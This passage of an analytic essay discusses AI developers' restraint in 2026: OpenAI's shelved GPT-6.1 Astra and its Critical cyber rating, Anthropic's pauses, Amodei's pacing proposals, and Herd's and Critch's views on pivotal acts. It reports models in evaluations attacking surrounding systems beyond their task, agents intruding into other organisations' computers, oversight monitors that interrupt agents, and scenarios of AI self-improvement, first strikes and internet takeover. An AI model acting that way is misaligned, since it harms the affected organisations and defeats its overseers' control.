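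But the sacrifice was temporary. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI kept the underlying model for further training, and that Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the day the news came out. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November. Customers who would have had the shelved model in October therefore waited 17 to 47 days for its successor. In a document published on 18 November, OpenAI described its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra as a delay to allow more time to meet its safety criteria.

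### A decisive ability that arrived with a product

OpenAI did release the earlier GPT-6 Astra to customers in September, with restrictions. It had built Astra as a general model. After a few days of internal tests in early August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra had reached that level.

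OpenAI rates a model Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop working attacks on them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at this level.

An ability like this matters for pivotal tasks because one way to stop other AI projects is to sabotage their computers. Astra's rating doesn't show that it could do this everywhere, and the effect would probably not last, since developers could restore their data and rebuild with better security. The ability appeared in a model that OpenAI was preparing for ordinary customers, and the company learned of it by testing. If an ability needed for a real pivotal task arrives in the same way, a system able to do the task will exist before anyone has decided to attempt it, and that system will be a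 general agent.

OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend access to people who defend computer systems. Everyone else got the same general agent with stronger refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This limits access, but OpenAI and the people it selects still have the full ability. Yudkowsky's argument for a pivotal task also starts from a situation in which very few actors have a dangerous ability.

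The public version also mildly limits the model's autonomy. A monitor checks the model's reasoning and actions, and when it stops a task, a ChatGPT or Codex user may have to review the action before the agent continues. OpenAI warns that this will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks. It plans to reduce unnecessary interruptions, so the limit will probably loosen if the monitor becomes more accurate.

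Whether Astra itself stays within bounds depends on the test. OpenAI simulated a cyber evaluation in which a model could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. But Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a different simulation. OpenAI's result is good evidence about the behaviour OpenAI trained and tested for, but the institute's finding is a reason not to assume that Astra will behave the same way in other situations.

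### Anthropic's changing commitments

Anthropic once pledged to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The reasoning is that a careful developer who stops alone may only give the lead to a less careful one. Ucar's objection to building oracles is similar.

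In mid-August, while OpenAI was announcing its pause, Anthropic said its most capable models did not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a reversal of the two companies' usual roles. But by the end of the month, Anthropic had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It had dropped a promise to pause under certain conditions, but could still choose to do so.

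Anthropic's longest delay began in the month it dropped the pledge. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that the company held back its model Mythos from February to June. Amodei thought the company had probably lost a significant part of its several-month lead as a result.

On 30 November Amodei announced further measures. Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained network) from theft. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the decision. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees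 to safety projects. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

Pretraining is the stage at which a model learns from existing text. Delaying it holds back everything Anthropic might later make from the model, whether an agent or a system that only answers questions, so this delay doesn't favour non-agentic systems.

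Another measure does restrict what a system may do. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research that makes future models more capable, though it may use it for alignment and security work. If the company trained such a model every three months, the rule would bar each one from capabilities research for about 15% of the time before the next one. Amodei wants a law that makes every leading laboratory wait 60 to 90 days, which would cover most of the time between models at the same rate.

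Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check when pretraining starts. Anthropic had also already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the filing for its stock market listing on 26 October. Meanwhile, it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. The blogger still believes the delay was real, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That seems right, and it means Anthropic gave up some future capability but very few current sales.

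### Models that stay inside the laboratory

By late November some employees of both companies doubted that their newest models would ever reach the public. Exame reports that more than two dozen people with knowledge of the discussions spoke to Axios, describing unreleased models that were better at mathematics, science and AI research but harder to control. The companies were considering whether to keep future frontier models in-house or to stop training more advanced ones. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had called for a limit on the most powerful systems until there were reliable ways to control them, but neither company had announced one.

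Anthropic pointed out that keeping a system inside the company doesn't remove the risk. It also doesn't stop the system from doing important work. Exame reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the help of a research version of Claude, and that the communities around Lean and its mathematics library say they have formally verified it. If so, a person completed one of the tasks on Ngo's 2022 list by working with a model that ordinary customers could not buy. The first system to do a pivotal task could also be one its developer had decided not to sell.

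### How long the restraint lasted

The measures with a known length were short compared with the time it takes to develop a new kind of AI.

| Measure | Form of restraint | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause in training | Delay | 2 weeks |
| OpenAI's September halt | Limit on autonomy, and delay | 11 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Not released, but replaced | 17 to 47 days until GPT-6.2 |
| Mythos | Delay | About 4 months |
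| Anthropic's next pretraining run | Delay | At least 6 weeks |
| Anthropic's rule on capabilities research | Limit on use | 14 days for each model |

These figures can't be added up, because some of the delays overlapped and other work continued during them. Suppose that a non-agentic system such as Scientist AI is three years behind agents (an invented figure). Even the four-month delay for Mythos would close only a ninth of that gap, and only if every other company building agents had waited too. Delays of this length could determine which kind of system comes first if the two are close, but they can't make up for years of neglecting non-agentic systems.

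### Why Amodei asks for coordination

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explained in September why he had come to want a slower pace. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and the summer's incidents suggested to him what a more capable group of misaligned agents could do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over much of the internet. He had thought earlier calls for a pause made little sense because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. Researchers can learn much more from current models, and he believed that an extra year or two, spent well, would greatly reduce the danger.

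Amodei proposed three steps for pacing AI development. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so that others could check its promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei said some forms of coordination between companies would need government support because they are legally difficult, presumably under competition law, which restricts what rivals may agree to. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman as agreeing that "we need to pace the frontier".

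Developers need to coordinate because their leads are short. According to figures Amodei gave in November, American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A company with a three-month lead that waits six weeks gives up nearly half of it. The year or two Amodei hopes for is longer than the American lead over China, so even a perfect agreement among American companies could not provide it unless China also slowed down or fell further behind. This is partly why he supports limits on chip exports.

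Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation of how Anthropic would discover this. He would also like Amodei to say whether a pause would be desirable if all the relevant parties joined. Mowshowitz reports that the laboratories have let evaluators in but have not given them the full access an employee has, partly to protect intellectual property.

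Others rejected a general slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, implied in September that the industry didn't need one, although Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns. President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. No government is willing to impose a limit, so each company decides for itself how long to wait, with investors watching. Anthropic's shares had been trading for 11 days when Amodei announced the six-week delay.

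### Herd's doubt that anyone would use the first AGI

A developer willing to hold an AI back may be even less willing to order it to stop everyone else. In a 2024 LessWrong post, *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Herd argued that the first AGI probably won't be used for a pivotal act, even if it does what its owners tell it. He expects AI to improve gradually enough that the first AGI won't be overwhelmingly powerful. Using it to shut down every other project would therefore be risky or bloody, and he doubts its owners would try.

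AGI would then spread to more and more owners. Herd thinks that any of them could have an AGI improve itself in secret and strike first, and that whoever did so would probably win. As an invented example, if each owner has an independent 2% chance of doing this in a given year, the chance that somebody does is about 18% with 10 owners and 64% with 50. Herd finds this outcome frighteningly likely, though he knows of good arguments that it isn't inevitable. It depends partly on whether the attacker has the advantage. If Drexler's defenders can prepare first and with far greater resources, a secret attack might fail.

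The events of 2026 fit the first half of Herd's argument. OpenAI and Anthropic treated their agents' intrusions into other organisations' computers as serious failures, and it is hard to imagine either company ordering an intrusion into every rival's computers. Doing so would be unethical and criminal, and it could drive away the customers and investors both companies need. A government would have fewer legal worries and might regard the same act as national defence. Neither company believed in 2026 that it had only months left to save the world, and people who did believe that might behave differently.

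If Herd is right, reluctance would add to the delay before anyone uses a system for a pivotal task. The first AGI might be able to do the task but spend years writing software instead. People could eventually choose a less agentic system for the task if it frightened them less.

### Critch's objections to intending a pivotal act

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, thinks that planning such an act does harm long before anyone carries it out. His 2022 post *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* describes an institution that plans to use AGI to shut down all other AGI projects by force, for example by sabotaging their computers. It would have to hire people who can tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. Other institutions would stop trusting and working with it. Its own staff would also trust one another less as the team grew, since new colleagues would not know one another well and some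 would leave for the organisations it planned to shut down.

The effect on rivals may be worse. A laboratory that learns of the plan has a reason to finish first, because if it finishes second it will be forced to close. It would also be unlikely to agree to slow down alongside the planner, so intending to perform a pivotal act could prevent the coordination Amodei is asking for.

Critch also disputes that governments' current inaction means one group will have to act alone. A team with a very capable AI could show outsiders what it can do, and those outsiders might then support regulation they had previously ignored. In a later post he recommended aiming for pivotal processes, in which many people and institutions together bring about a decisive change, rather than an act by a single group.

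The incidents of 2026 were an unplanned demonstration of this kind. In response, laboratories paused and admitted outside evaluators, and the United States set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. This supports Critch somewhat, because few of those involved needed a theoretical argument to persuade them. But the pauses lasted weeks and a hotline only passes on news, so neither is close to a pivotal outcome. Yudkowsky could fairly answer that he expected a response of this size.

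A pivotal process would also need different help from AI. Amodei's third step, for instance, needs the kind of monitoring that Ngo suggested to Yudkowsky in 2021. A system could study chip sales, satellite images and electricity use, and estimate the probability that somebody is hiding a large training run. Human inspectors could then visit the site, so the system would not have to act itself.
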